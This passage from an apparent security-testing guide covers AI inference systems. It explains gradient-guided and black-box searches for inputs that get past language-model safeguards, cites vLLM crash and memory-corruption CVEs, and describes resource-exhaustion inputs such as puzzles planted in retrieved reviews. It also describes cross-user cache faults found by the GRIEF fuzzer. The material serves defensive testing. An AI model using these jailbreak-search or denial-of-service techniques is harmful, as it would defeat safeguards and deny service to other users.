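The formula adds up the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens, each calculated as if the model had already produced the ones before it.

Searching for text inputs is difficult because the program cannot change a token by a small amount and can only replace it with another token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens. Even if the program replaces only one of the 20 at a time, it has about two million options at each step, and running the model on all of them would take far too long.

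The model converts each token to a list of numbers, so a white-box tester can still calculate a gradient. But the gradient describes the effect of a slight change to those numbers, and replacing a token usually changes them a lot. Suppose a single number *v* represents a token and the quantity to maximise is *v* − *v*². At *v* = 0, the gradient is 1, so the estimated effect of moving to 2 is to add 2, but the move would actually subtract 2. With pixels, the program could take a smaller step, but here there may be no token between 0 and 2.

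*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) works around this problem with a search called greedy coordinate gradient. The search uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements, then runs the model on some of them, keeps the one that works best, and repeats. It is called "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time and "greedy" because it takes the best option available at each step. Zou and colleagues used it to get around models' safeguards, and some of the texts they found on open models also worked on closed ones.

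The search produces a list of token IDs, but converting that list to text and tokenizing it again may produce a different list. The tester should therefore count only inputs that still cause the wrong output when submitted as text.

An input can give the chosen reply a high probability without causing a failure, because the model may begin as the attacker hoped and then correct itself in the next sentence. The search can use this probability as a guide, but the test oracle should evaluate complete replies generated with the production settings.

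An attacker without the weights can make random or informed changes to the text and keep those that help, as Square Attack does with images. This is much easier when the service returns log-probabilities. For example, a change might raise the probability that the reply begins with the desired word from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. An attacker who sees only text would need thousands of replies to notice, because even at the higher rate the word would appear only about once in 1,000 replies. With log-probabilities, one query before the change and one after it would show that the word's log-probability had risen by ln 10, or about 2.3.

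Many interfaces return log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, so the attacker gets no log-probability for the desired token until it enters that group. A setting that lets users raise the scores of individual tokens may move it into the group. The tester should therefore record which of these features each type of customer can use. Log-probabilities can also help someone copy parts of the model, which is a separate finding.

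OWASP estimates that prompt injection and similar attacks may take dozens to hundreds of crafted inputs, and notes that attackers can often use standard inputs already known to work. A tester should try those first, because if one succeeds, a long search is unnecessary.

### Why a failed search may mean little

A gradient search can fail because the gradient is useless, even when many harmful inputs exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can happen by accident, for example through rounding.

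Suppose the kettle classifier scores "intact" 10 points higher than "damaged". The probability of "damaged" is then about *e*⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045. The gradient of the loss −log *p*ᵧ is proportional to that probability. It is small, but PGD uses only its sign, so the search still works. Now suppose the developer multiplies all the scores by 20. The lead grows to 200 points, and the probability of "damaged" falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. That is too small for the usual 32-bit number format, so the computer stores it as zero. The gradient is then also zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. The classifier appears robust, although it gives every picture the same label as it did before the scores were multiplied.

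Croce and Hein found that almost every number in the gradient of a published CIFAR-10 model was zero, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the model's scores by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate result. They also designed a loss that compares differences between scores and stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same number. One of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD uses this loss.

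The software around a model can hide gradients too. If the image decoder rounds pixel values, a small change to the input usually has no effect, so the gradient through that step is zero. Nearest-neighbour resizing discards most of the original pixels, so their gradients are also zero. A tester who applies a gradient tool to the whole pipeline may wrongly conclude that the classifier is robust, because these steps keep the tool from getting useful gradients.

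Andriushchenko and colleagues show how large the error can be. They took digit classifiers that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ changes and tested them against ℓ₂ changes of up to 2.5. Accuracy under PGD was 69.2 per cent with one starting point and 36.0 per cent with 100. Under Square Attack, a black-box search that doesn't use gradients, it was 2.4 per cent. SignHunter, another black-box search that doesn't use gradients, left accuracy at 94.9 per cent because it tried only a restricted set of changes.

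Several checks can expose a weak test:

- Run the same search on an ordinary model that is known to be easy to fool, using the same code and image processing. If the search fails there too, the code is probably at fault.
- Increase the limit until the classifier fails. If every pixel can move by more than half the full range, the program can turn any picture plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70 per cent accuracy with a limit of 0.7, which only a weak attack could produce.
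- Add steps and starting points until the result stops changing. On one defended digit classifier in the Square Attack experiments, accuracy was 62.4 per cent after one run of PGD and 4.1 per cent after 10,000.
- Compare different searches. Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step, and a white-box search should do at least as well as a transferred or black-box one. If the weaker method wins, the stronger one is not working properly.
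- Try another loss. If the result changes greatly, the first loss may have given the search poor directions.

For language models, the tester should also vary the target reply, because a search for one exact sentence may fail even though the model would say the same thing in different words. Passing these checks makes it less likely that the search failed for a trivial reason, but it doesn't prove that the model is robust. An attacker who knows how a particular defence works may still design a better search.

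### How robust current models are

Image classifiers with ordinary training have almost no resistance to these searches. Square Attack fooled three ImageNet models on at least 99.7 per cent of the images they had labelled correctly, with up to 10,000 queries per image and no access to the weights.

Models trained to resist attacks do much better, but they still make many errors. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 of these models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 labels. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of originally correct answers that the attack made wrong.

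| Images and limit | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21% |

These are the best results, and a typical defended model is much less robust. The 30 defended ImageNet models averaged 46.69 per cent accuracy under attack. Defended models also tend to be less accurate on ordinary pictures, which a client would have to weigh against the gain in robustness.

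The newest model in Bunzel's collection dates from 2024, so the table may miss later progress. The table also covers only small changes within fixed limits, so the best ImageNet model might do better or worse than 62 per cent against stickers or cropped pictures. The shop's own classifier could be weaker than any model listed if nobody trained it to resist attacks.

Language models are harder to compare because text has no equivalent of the pixel limit. A sentence can keep its meaning when every word is rewritten, or reverse it when one word is replaced. Most results are therefore success rates for one attack on one model. The earlier experiments with forged markers showed that a model that resists a plain injected instruction may still obey a forged turn almost every time. Searching can also undo most of a repair's benefit, as it did when Zhan and colleagues blocked genuine control tokens.

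Developers publish their own attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany many new models. To interpret a rate, readers need to know how many attempts it allows and whether the attacker could revise the text after each refusal. A rate for fixed prompts is a minimum estimate of what an attacker could achieve by searching for prompts that work.

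## Requests that crash or exhaust the server

An attacker who cannot make the shop's assistant give a wrong answer may still be able to stop it from answering anyone. Some requests crash the engine because an unexpected value raises an error that the code doesn't handle. Others corrupt memory by making the program that unpacks an image or a list of numbers write outside the space reserved for that data. This can also crash the server or, in the worst case, let the attacker run code on it. A request can also exhaust the server without causing an error if it takes far more time or memory to process than to send.

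The published cases below all come from vLLM. Its code is public and its developers publish detailed advisories, so a lack of similar cases from a closed engine would be weak evidence that that engine is safer.

### Values that stop the engine

The effect of an error depends on where it occurs. If the process that receives web requests catches it, the sender gets an error message and other users are unaffected. The engine core works on many requests at once, so an uncaught error there ends every answer in progress.

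One such error came from a picture of a single pixel. Programs store a colour picture as a grid of numbers, but they list its dimensions in different orders. A photograph 600 pixels high and 800 wide is (600, 800, 3) with its three colour channels last and (3, 600, 800) with them first. Software can usually work out the order because no ordinary photograph has 600 colour channels. A single colour pixel with its channels last is (1, 1, 3), but so is a greyscale picture one pixel high and three wide with its channel first.

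OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026) describes a fault, CVE-2026-22773, in vision models that use the Idefics3 design. The image processor treated the image's first dimension as its channels and so miscalculated the number of patches, or small tiles, in the picture. It counted 17, but the model had produced features for nine. The function that divides those features among the images in the request requires the sizes to add up exactly, so it raised an error. Nothing caught the error, and the engine core exited.

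The advisory suggests two repairs. The first rejects images below a minimum size, which stops this one. The second catches the error and returns a message to the sender, which would also protect the server from any other image that produced the wrong number of patches. Nobody can list all of those images in advance. The fault affected versions from 0.6.4 up to but not including 0.12.0. The same image could be harmless on a server running a model with a different design.

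In another case, CVE-2026-55514, the request was ordinary. vLLM has an optional feature that lets a client send prompt embeddings instead of text. These are the lists of numbers that a model would normally look up for each token. Some vision models calculate token positions with a scheme called M-RoPE, whose code requires a list of token numbers.

A developer had added an assertion to this code that stopped the program if the list of token numbers did not exist. According to CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN719* (2026), a French security bulletin that reprints the vLLM advisories, the assertion was there to satisfy a tool that checks the types of variables before the program runs. A request to the completions interface that contained only embeddings had no token numbers, so the assertion failed and the whole server shut down.

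MITRE's *vLLM denial of service via prompt embeds on M-RoPE models* (2026) lists vLLM versions from 0.12.0 up to but not including 0.24.0 as affected by a crash. The server had to have prompt embeddings turned on and be running a model that uses M-RoPE. Requests to the chat interface did not cause the crash, because the chat template always produces some tokens. Otherwise, a request copied almost word for word from the example in vLLM's documentation was enough, so a legitimate customer trying out the feature could have taken the service down by accident.

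The person who reported the fault proposed replacing the missing list with dummy token numbers. This works because the position code uses only the length of the list when the request has no images. If an engine runs the position code for every request, that code must return a sensible result for every kind of prompt the engine accepts. The typed placeholder without an image, described earlier, also broke this step.

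### A bad value that the engine makes itself

The invalid value in CVE-2026-54234 first appeared inside the engine, so checking every field of an incoming request would not have prevented the vulnerability. It involved speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a small, fast "drafter" propose several tokens that the main model checks in one pass. When the main model rejects a token, the engine chooses a replacement, called a recovered token.

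The model in the report, a compressed version of Qwen3-0.6B, had a vocabulary size of 151,936. Numbering starts at zero, so the last valid token number was 151,935. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3542* (2026) traces the fault through the engine:

1. The engine produced 151,936 as a recovered token, one past the end of the vocabulary.
2. The next step treated this as the request's real next token but, because it was out of range, changed it to −1.
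3. The drafter copied −1 into the input for the following step.
4. The model tried to process token −1, a check on the GPU failed, and the worker process crashed.

The engine stores drafted tokens in fixed-length rows and fills the unused positions with −1. Most rows contain several, so a −1 would not have looked wrong in a log. The fault was a −1 in the first position, where a real token belonged. Stopping at step 1 and returning an error for that request alone would have been much safer than replacing one invalid number with another.

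To cause the crash, the reporter needed several overlapping requests, some cancelled midway, with features such as structured output and stop phrases turned on. Each request was valid, so a filter for malformed requests would have let them through, although Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* calls the workload "malformed". Red Hat's temporary remedy is to let only trusted clients reach the affected interface, which uses a protocol called gRPC.

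The records differ on which versions have the fault. The reporter confirmed it on 0.17.1 and did not check others. OSV lists versions from 0.17.1 onwards, while NVD's *CVE-2026-54234*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists all versions before 0.24.0. A tester who finds version 0.16 should try to reproduce the crash on a copy of the server instead of relying on either range.

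Tool definitions have caused a simpler crash. An application sends a model a schema describing the inputs of each tool it can call, which may include a text pattern that an input must match. vLLM versions from 0.8.0 up to but not including 0.9.0 did not check the schema's "pattern" and "type" fields before processing them. MITRE's *CVE-2025-48944* (2025) notes that one bad request crashed the worker, which stayed down until someone restarted it.

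### Files that corrupt memory

Python usually raises an error when code tries to use a position outside a list. Image decoders and numerical libraries are mostly written in C or C++ for speed, and code in those languages can write past the end of the memory reserved for it without raising an error. If it overwrites something important, the program may crash much later. An attacker who controls what the code writes and knows the memory layout may be able to make the program run code of their choosing.

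Operating systems make this harder by placing a program's memory at random addresses each time it starts, a defence called address space layout randomisation. An attacker then has to guess the addresses, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program, which staff would notice.

CVE-2026-22778 weakened that defence. According to NVD, when someone sent an invalid image to vLLM, the image library Pillow raised an error, and vLLM returned the error text to the sender. The text included a memory address from the program. With it, an attacker needed about eight (2³) guesses instead of four billion (about 2³²), so the message revealed about 29 of the 32 unknown bits.

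The address alone does no damage, but according to the record, an attacker could run code on the server by combining it with a second flaw, in the JPEG2000 decoder used by the OpenCV and FFmpeg libraries. A crafted file could make the decoder write past the end of a block of memory. vLLM fixed its vulnerability in version 0.14.1.

A tester can report the problem without building that attack. Sending a damaged image to a test copy and searching the reply for memory addresses is enough to show the leak, and an inventory of the image libraries shows whether the vulnerable decoder is present. The leak and the decoder flaw should be separate findings, because hiding the address makes the decoder flaw much harder to exploit but may not stop an image from crashing the server.

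Prompt embeddings led to another kind of memory corruption. A client can send them as a sparse tensor, a compact format that lists only the nonzero numbers and their positions. To expand a five-place tensor, the server reserves five places, fills them with zeros and writes each listed number at its position. If the tensor lists a number at position 7, the server writes outside the reserved space.

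PyTorch, the numerical library that vLLM uses, can check the positions first. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* reports that PyTorch 2.8.0 turned this check off by default, and vLLM did not add its own. An invalid position could crash the server and potentially let an attacker run code. vLLM's developers first responded by turning the embeddings feature off by default, which left the flaw in place for operators who turned it back on, as NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) records. The later entry covers vLLM versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.13.0. A tester should therefore copy the client's settings exactly, since a server with default settings may not be vulnerable.

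### Valid requests that cost too much

Messages of the same length can require very different amounts of computation. In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible, and reported that they increased energy use by a factor of 10 to 200. The researchers made language models process more tokens, for example with text that the tokenizer splits into many small pieces. They also used inputs that left fewer zeros inside the network, so that hardware that saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero could skip fewer of them.

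An attacker has less control over how much computation an ordinary image classifier does, because the classifier resizes every picture to the same dimensions and then performs the same number of operations. The decoder's workload can vary more, because it has to unpack the original file before the resizing.

#### Long answers

A language model runs once for each token of its answer, so the computation a request takes depends heavily on when the model stops. If the model gives its end-of-text token the same probability *q* at every step, the average answer is 1/*q* tokens long. That is 200 tokens at *q* = 0.005 and 2,000 at *q* = 0.0005. An attacker can use the text search described earlier to look for inputs that lower this probability, instead of inputs that make a particular reply more likely.

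Reasoning models offer an easier route, because a hard puzzle can greatly lengthen the reasoning they write out. If a customer's 100-token question normally leads to 200 tokens of output, but a puzzle of the same length leads to 20,000, the model has to run 100 times as often. Generating each token also requires looking up the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and those look-ups increase roughly 5,000-fold, from about 40,000 to about 202 million. The total time rises by a factor of between 100 and 5,000, depending on the share spent on look-ups. With the example model from the first section, which stores 128 KiB per token, the stored keys and values would also take up about 2.4 GiB of GPU memory by the end of the answer.

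The final answer may be correct, so a tester who checks only answers would miss the attack. The useful measurement is the number of output tokens, including hidden working, divided by the number for a harmless request of similar length. For the puzzle in the example, this ratio is 100, and a limit of 4,000 output tokens would reduce it to at most 20. The amount of computation could still rise by more than 20 times, because there would be about 210 times as many look-ups. A low limit may also cut off some legitimate answers.

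The shop, not the customer, would pay for the tokens in a long answer. An attacker could also put the puzzle in a product review, and the assistant might start working on it whenever another customer asked about that product. A test should therefore measure output length for text that the assistant retrieves as well as for text that customers type.

#### Output rules

Many engines can force an answer to follow a format, such as a form with fixed fields. The engine turns the format's rules into a grammar and, at each step, excludes tokens that would break it. If customers can supply the rules, even a short set may create a lot of work for the server.

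Suppose a rule allows only the letters *a* and *b*, and requires the tenth letter from the end to be an *a*. A program that reads from left to right can't predict where the text will end, so it has to track which of the last ten letters were *a*. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. Changing "tenth" to "twentieth" gives 2²⁰, or about a million, so software that builds a full table of the possibilities would need about 1,000 times as much memory. Software that doesn't build the table in advance may handle the same rule easily. The tester should find out which grammar library the server uses, then measure how long it takes to prepare increasingly complex rules.

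#### Slow preparation

CVE-2025-46560 caused delays before the request reached the model. For Phi-4 multimodal, vLLM replaced each image or audio placeholder in the prompt with several tokens, and it copied the entire token list for every replacement. A prompt with 1,000 placeholders required 1,000 copies of a list with at least 1,000 entries, or at least a million steps. A prompt with 10,000 placeholders required at least 100 million.

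Programmers call this quadratic time. If an input of length *n* takes *c* × *n*² seconds, where *c* is a constant, an input ten times as long takes

*c* × (10*n*)² = 100 × *c* × *n*²,

which is 100 times as long. OSV's *GHSA-vc6m-hm49-g9qg* (2025) includes measurements:

| Input size | Time (seconds) | Compared with half the size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | – |
| 200 | 0.007 | 3.5 times |
| 400 | 0.028 | 4.0 times |
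| 800 | 0.136 | 4.9 times |
| 1,600 | 0.616 | 4.5 times |
| 3,200 | 2.707 | 4.4 times |
| 6,400 | 11.854 | 4.4 times |

If the time were exactly quadratic, every row of the last column would be 4, so the growth was slightly faster than quadratic. From the smallest input to the largest, the size grew 64-fold and the time nearly 6,000-fold. If the time grew only quadratically beyond the largest input, an input of 64,000 would take about 20 minutes.

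The measured times don't fit "exponential" growth, a term the advisory also uses and which would be much worse. Under exponential growth, adding the same amount to the input always multiplies the time by the same factor. Going from 100 to 200 multiplied the time by 3.5, so two more increases of 100 would have brought it to about 0.086 seconds at 400, but the measured time was 0.028 seconds. Version 0.8.5 fixed the fault. The advisory recommends going through the prompt once and writing each token to a new list, so that doubling the input only doubles the work.

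#### Limits that take effect too late

A limit on request size doesn't protect a server's memory if the server reads the whole request before checking it. vLLM's speech-to-text interface accepts audio files of up to 25 MB by default, but versions 0.22.0 and 0.23.0 read the whole upload into memory before checking its size, a fault recorded as CVE-2026-55646. Ten simultaneous 2 GB uploads could require 20 GB of memory before the server rejected any of them. The advisory that CERT-Renater reprints recommends reading at most one byte more than the limit, which is enough to determine that a file is too large.

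A server can also limit the wrong quantity. The same advisory mentions an earlier vLLM fault in which a compressed audio file passed the size check and then expanded. A 25 MB recording at 16 kilobits per second lasts almost three and a half hours. If the server stores it as 16,000 four-byte numbers per second of sound, it takes up 800 MB, 32 times the file's size.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486* (2026) describes a flaw in interfaces that turn token numbers back into text. Until version 0.26.0, they decoded whatever lists the client sent and only then applied limits on length or response size. Decoding didn't require running a model, so a tester who monitored only the GPU might have seen an idle server while its CPU and memory were overloaded.

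### How testers find these faults

The tester starts with a valid request and changes one field at a time, concentrating on the smallest and largest permitted values and those just outside the range, because programmers often make mistakes at these boundaries.

| Field | Values to send | What they may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | One pixel, very long and thin, the largest allowed | Confused dimensions or a wrong patch count |
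| Prompt format | Text only, token numbers only, embeddings only, nothing | Code that relies on a missing part |
| Token numbers | −1, 0, the last valid number, the next number | Errors at the ends of the vocabulary |
| Attached files | One fewer or one more than the placeholders | Look-ups in a list that is too short |
| Upload size | At the limit and just above it | A check that happens after the file is in memory |
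| Tool schema | An unknown type, an invalid pattern, many nested levels | Unchecked or slow processing of rules |

After each unusual request, the tester sends a simple question whose answer is known. If the server rejects the unusual request with a clear message and then answers the question, it has passed. An internal error followed by a normal answer is a minor fault. If the server also fails to answer the question, the engine has probably stopped. The researcher who reported the speculative decoding crash used a follow-up request like this to show that the server remained down.

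Fuzzing automates the search for these requests. A program generates thousands of altered requests and sends them one at a time. When one causes a failure, the program saves it and restarts the server. It can then remove parts of the saved request to give the developers a small example that still causes the failure. The web interface rejects nearly all completely random data, so it is more efficient to generate correctly formatted requests with strange contents. More of these reach the image decoder, the grammar software and the engine core.

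Memory corruption needs a separate check because it may not cause an immediate crash. The tester can build the decoder with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it reads or writes outside its reserved memory. Running the decoder without the model lets the fuzzer try many more files in the same time.

Fuzzing one field at a time will miss faults that only a combination of features triggers. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-44223* (2026) describes a crash in versions before 0.20.0 that required both a particular mode of speculative decoding and a request with a repetition penalty, a common setting that discourages the model from reusing words.

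Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical. Twenty features that can each be on or off give 2²⁰ configurations, just over a million. Testing every pair takes far fewer, because each configuration tests all 190 pairs at once. Eight well-chosen configurations are enough to test each pair in all four arrangements: both on, both off, and each on without the other. These would cover the repetition-penalty and prompt-embeddings crashes if the tester treats the type of model as one of the features. They might miss the recovered-token crash, which involved speculative decoding, structured output, overlapping requests and cancellation together. The tester should therefore also run the client's actual configuration and one with as many features turned on as the server allows.

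To find requests that could exhaust the server, the tester measures resource use per byte sent. Suppose an ordinary 1,000-byte question uses two seconds of GPU time, or 0.002 seconds per byte. A 500-byte request that uses 60 seconds takes 0.12 seconds per byte, which is 60 times as much. The tester should calculate this separately for the GPU, the processor, memory and output tokens, since measuring GPU time alone would barely have shown the slow placeholder replacement.

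Measuring how the cost grows can reveal a problem before it does any harm. If *t*(*n*) is the time for an input of size *n*, the growth exponent is

log₂(*t*(2*n*) / *t*(*n*)).

The growth exponent is 1 when doubling the input doubles the time and 2 when the time is quadratic. The last two measurements in the timing table give an exponent of log₂(11.854 / 2.707), or about 2.1. At that rate, a tenfold longer input would take about 135 times as long. A tester can estimate this from requests that last a few seconds, without sending the one that would last 20 minutes.

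All of these tests belong on an isolated server with its own memory and time limits, because even a small probe may crash it. Testers can find some faults without sending a live request. Instead of uploading a large file, the person who reported the audio upload fault wrote a script that examined vLLM's source code and confirmed that the program read the file before checking its size. A tester can do the same for any open-source engine, then send one file slightly above the limit to the isolated server and record how much memory it uses before rejecting the file.

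## Requests that affect other users' requests

Some requests harm other users of a server without stopping it. One customer's request may change another customer's answer, make them wait half a minute for a reply, or reveal what they recently asked.

### What requests share

Requests in the same batch go through the model together, so anything that slows a step delays all of them.

Requests can also share cached blocks. As *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains, the hash that identifies a block normally doesn't include the sender's identity, so a match depends only on the text. With blocks of 16 tokens, two prompts whose first 40 tokens agree can share two full blocks, or 32 tokens. Sharing gives correct answers as long as each block holds the data its hash describes. If the engine assigns a block to a new request and reads it before writing valid data, the new request may use data left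 over from another user's request.

Operators can also serve many customised versions of one model by using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. The common type, LoRA, replaces a calculation *Wx* with

*Wx* + *BAx*,

where *W* is a large table of the original weights, and *A* and *B* are two much smaller tables. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 adds about 131,000, so one copy of the original model can serve many customers, each with their own adapter, in the same batch. The engine has to apply the right adapter to each request. It also has to keep their cached blocks apart, because the same text produces different keys and values under different adapters.

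A tester who sends one request at a time to an idle server will not find faults in this sharing. On a busy server, other users' requests can trigger a fault, but only by chance. Suppose a fault appears only when another request arrives within a particular 5-millisecond window, and other requests arrive at random, at an average of two a second. Each attempt then has about a 1 per cent chance of triggering the fault, and a tester who makes 50 attempts would miss it about 60 per cent of the time. A tester who controls both requests can aim for the window on every attempt.

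### Fuzzing the timing of requests

GRIEF, the fuzzer that Zhao and colleagues built, treats timing as part of the input. Its inputs are traces, which are lists of timed events from several clients. A short invented trace might look like this:

| Time | Event | Prompt family |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Send request 1 | Kettle |
| 4 ms | Send request 2 | Toaster |
| 9 ms | Cancel request 1 | – |
| 12 ms | Send request 3 | Kettle |

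Each request has its own number, so a later event can cancel it or disconnect its client. A request's prompt family determines its text. Requests 1 and 3 have identical text, so if GRIEF reruns the trace with different timing and request 3 gets a different answer, the prompt cannot be the reason. GRIEF generates each prompt with an opening that several families can share and an ending that belongs to one family, so it can determine which parts of the cache two requests should share.

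GRIEF changes traces in three ways:

- **Timing mutations** keep the same events but move them. If request 3 arrives at 8 ms, it overlaps with request 1 instead of following its cancellation.
- **Event mutations** add, remove or alter events, for example by replacing the cancellation with a dropped connection.
- **Splicing mutations** join parts of different traces. GRIEF then adjusts the times and request numbers, and removes any cancellation whose request is no longer there.

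"Greybox" means that GRIEF uses partial information about what happens inside the server. It records response times, results, resource use and KV-cache events, and keeps traces that cause strange behaviour or put the server under heavy pressure. It also uses these records to choose what to splice. For example, it can follow the part of one trace that fills the cache with the busiest part of another, which makes the engine evict and reuse blocks under load.

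### Separating faults from noise

After each trace, GRIEF checks for timeouts, stalls, corrupted output, a much slower first token, and cache memory that the engine has not released. A failed check only queues the trace for confirmation, because busy servers often produce odd results.

To confirm a changed answer, GRIEF uses a relational check, which compares two runs of the same prompt. It replays the trace with random sampling turned off and log-probabilities turned on, then finds the first token that differs from the original answer. At that position it calculates

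Δ = log *p*(replayed token) − log *p*(original token),

using the replay's probabilities for both. GRIEF dismisses the difference if the original token is among the *N* most likely and Δ is below a tolerance, ε. Otherwise it treats the difference as a real fault.

Suppose the shop's assistant originally wrote "30" where the replay has "14". If the replay gave "14" a probability of 0.50 and "30" a probability of 0.48, then Δ = ln(0.50 / 0.48), or about 0.04. With ε set at 0.1, GRIEF would dismiss the mismatch, since harmless rounding differences between batches can reverse the ranking of two tokens this close in probability. If the replay instead gave "14" a probability of 0.97 and "30" only 0.001, Δ would be ln 970, or about 6.9. Rounding is very unlikely to cause a gap that large, so the original request probably ran on different data.

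The rule uses only the first difference because the two answers continue from different text after that point. The rule can miss real faults, since stale cache data might also change which of two nearly equally likely tokens is chosen. Zhao and colleagues accept this to avoid false reports. They don't give the values of *N* and ε they used, so another tester would have to choose them, for instance by measuring how large Δ becomes when ordinary requests run in batches of different sizes.

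GRIEF's structural checks inspect the cache directly for blocks that the engine stored under one adapter and reused under another, and for hashes that have pointed to two different contents. They may expose a fault before any answer changes. GRIEF reports such a finding only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the replays, which means at least seven out of ten. The checks need an engine that publishes its cache events, so a customer of a hosted model cannot run them.

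### What GRIEF found

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each. They used a model with only half a billion parameters so that they could run more traces. The small model also left the hardware with plenty of spare capacity, so overload is unlikely to explain the failures.

| Failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted or wrongly shared data | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
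| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or stall | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The published totals differ. The table adds up to 13 findings, but the paper's text gives 15, including ten that developers had confirmed and two with CVE numbers. In July 2026, Brachfeld gave 16 findings, including ten confirmed and four with CVE numbers. The extra CVEs may come from CVE requests that were still pending when the paper appeared. The number of confirmed findings is the safest figure to cite because it is ten in every version.

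### Fluent answers with the wrong number

Zhao and colleagues tested whether corrupted cache data could change a useful answer by giving a larger model, Qwen3-8B, arithmetic word problems with known solutions. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside an ordinary request, and ten times alongside a request that triggered one of the vLLM faults.

In one problem, a woman gets 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party, and 15 from her mother. The correct total is 24 + 48 + 15 = 87, which the model gave every time the problem ran alone. When the problem ran alongside the trigger request, the model answered 63 every time. It left out the friend's 24 and added only 48 and 15, in a confident and well-written explanation. In another case, the model stated 3,200 before doing any working, then correctly calculated 1,240.

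In a third, less clear example, the model correctly reached 20 but kept rechecking its work until the reply was cut off. The scoring program then extracted 40 because it was the last number in the text. The trigger had disturbed the reply, but the model never gave 40 as its result. Testers should therefore save whole replies, not just the extracted answers. These examples show that the effect can occur, but the paper doesn't report what share of problems went wrong.

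Zhao and colleagues replaced the text of the trigger request with a repeated marker string and then with a long run of digits, and each affected problem produced exactly the same corrupted answer as before. An attacker could therefore corrupt an answer but not choose its content. The result also makes it doubtful that the wrong values came from the trigger request's text, although the paper elsewhere describes one as copied from another request.

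The university's account goes further, with Brachfeld saying that one user's private prompt sometimes appeared in another user's session. The paper's detailed experiments show altered answers but no leaked prompts. They cover only one of its seven corruption findings, so the two descriptions may refer to different faults. A tester can check for leaks by putting a different random string in each simulated customer's message and searching every reply for strings from other customers' messages.

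#### The disputed CVE

The corruption itself is disputed. The fault, CVE-2026-7141, affects vLLM versions up to 0.19.0 and is recorded as the use of an uninitialised resource, which means that the engine reads data before anything has set it to a proper value. In April 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-7141 Detail* recommended a patch. By late August, the entry in the GCVE vulnerability database (2026) stated that the patch had not fixed the problem and marked the fault as disputed. It quotes a third party who thinks the answers may differ only because vLLM groups requests into batches of different shapes, which changes the rounding. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) also lists the fault as disputed.

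The experiment provides some evidence against rounding as the explanation, because the answers did not change when the problems ran alongside an ordinary request. However, the trigger request may have produced batches of a different shape from the ordinary one, in which case the comparison would not rule out rounding. Rounding could also explain why three trigger texts gave identical results, since it depends on the shape of the batch and not on what the other request says. As further evidence against rounding, Zhao and colleagues count all seven corruption findings among those that the engines' developers reproduced and accepted.

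The log-probability gap at the first changed token would be useful evidence, but the paper doesn't report it for these examples. A tester could also repeat the experiment in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which is meant to stop the batch from affecting rounding. If the wrong answers remained, batch-dependent rounding would be an unlikely cause. If they disappeared, rounding would be a more likely cause, but the mode also changes which programs run on the GPU, so it might hide a real fault.

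### One client that stopped the others

A second vLLM experiment measured delay. Eight simulated customers sent requests continuously while Zhao and colleagues recorded the time to first token, which is how long each customer waited for an answer to begin. Another client then repeatedly sent one kind of request. It used only documented settings and never had more than one request in progress.

| Phase | Customers' requests that progressed | Median time to first token | 99th percentile |
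|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3,618 | 12.1 ms | 26.8 ms |
| During, 47 minutes | 16 | 18.8 s | 30.7 s |
| After | 3,552 | 12.2 ms | 23.4 ms |

The median rose about 1,550-fold by these figures, though the paper's text gives 1,361-fold. Both numbers understate the harm, because the median covers only the 16 requests that received a first token. The customers' other requests made no measurable progress until the client stopped. The server reported no errors.

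The researchers traced a similar run with eBPF, a Linux tool for observing what the operating system does. They found that the GPU was idle between steps, whereas long queues usually form because a computationally heavy request keeps the GPU busy. The client's request added work on the CPU at every step, and the operating system repeatedly paused the loop that drives the engine. vLLM's own scheduling rules could not restore fairness because they run inside that loop.

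A limit on simultaneous requests would not have stopped this client, because it never had more than one open. To find similar faults, the tester needs to simulate other users and compare their waiting times and completed answers before, during and after each unusual request, because error counts and GPU load could look normal throughout.

### A crash that no single request causes

GRIEF found a crash in SGLang after about two minutes and fewer than 200 rounds of fuzzing. The 53-event trace combined a crowded KV cache, prompts of mixed lengths, simultaneous requests for the base model and two adapters, and a burst of requests for one of those adapters. SGLang handled each condition on its own, but together they caused the scheduler's list of active adapters to differ from the adapters the server had loaded. The scheduler then built an invalid batch, an assertion failed and the server process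 stopped.

The server briefly kept answering other requests before it crashed, so its log showed a series of successes just before the end. A developer who examined only the last request would probably have blamed the wrong one. Because GRIEF had saved every event and its timing, Zhao and colleagues could replay the trace on a fresh server, which crashed in about ten seconds.

### What a faster first token reveals

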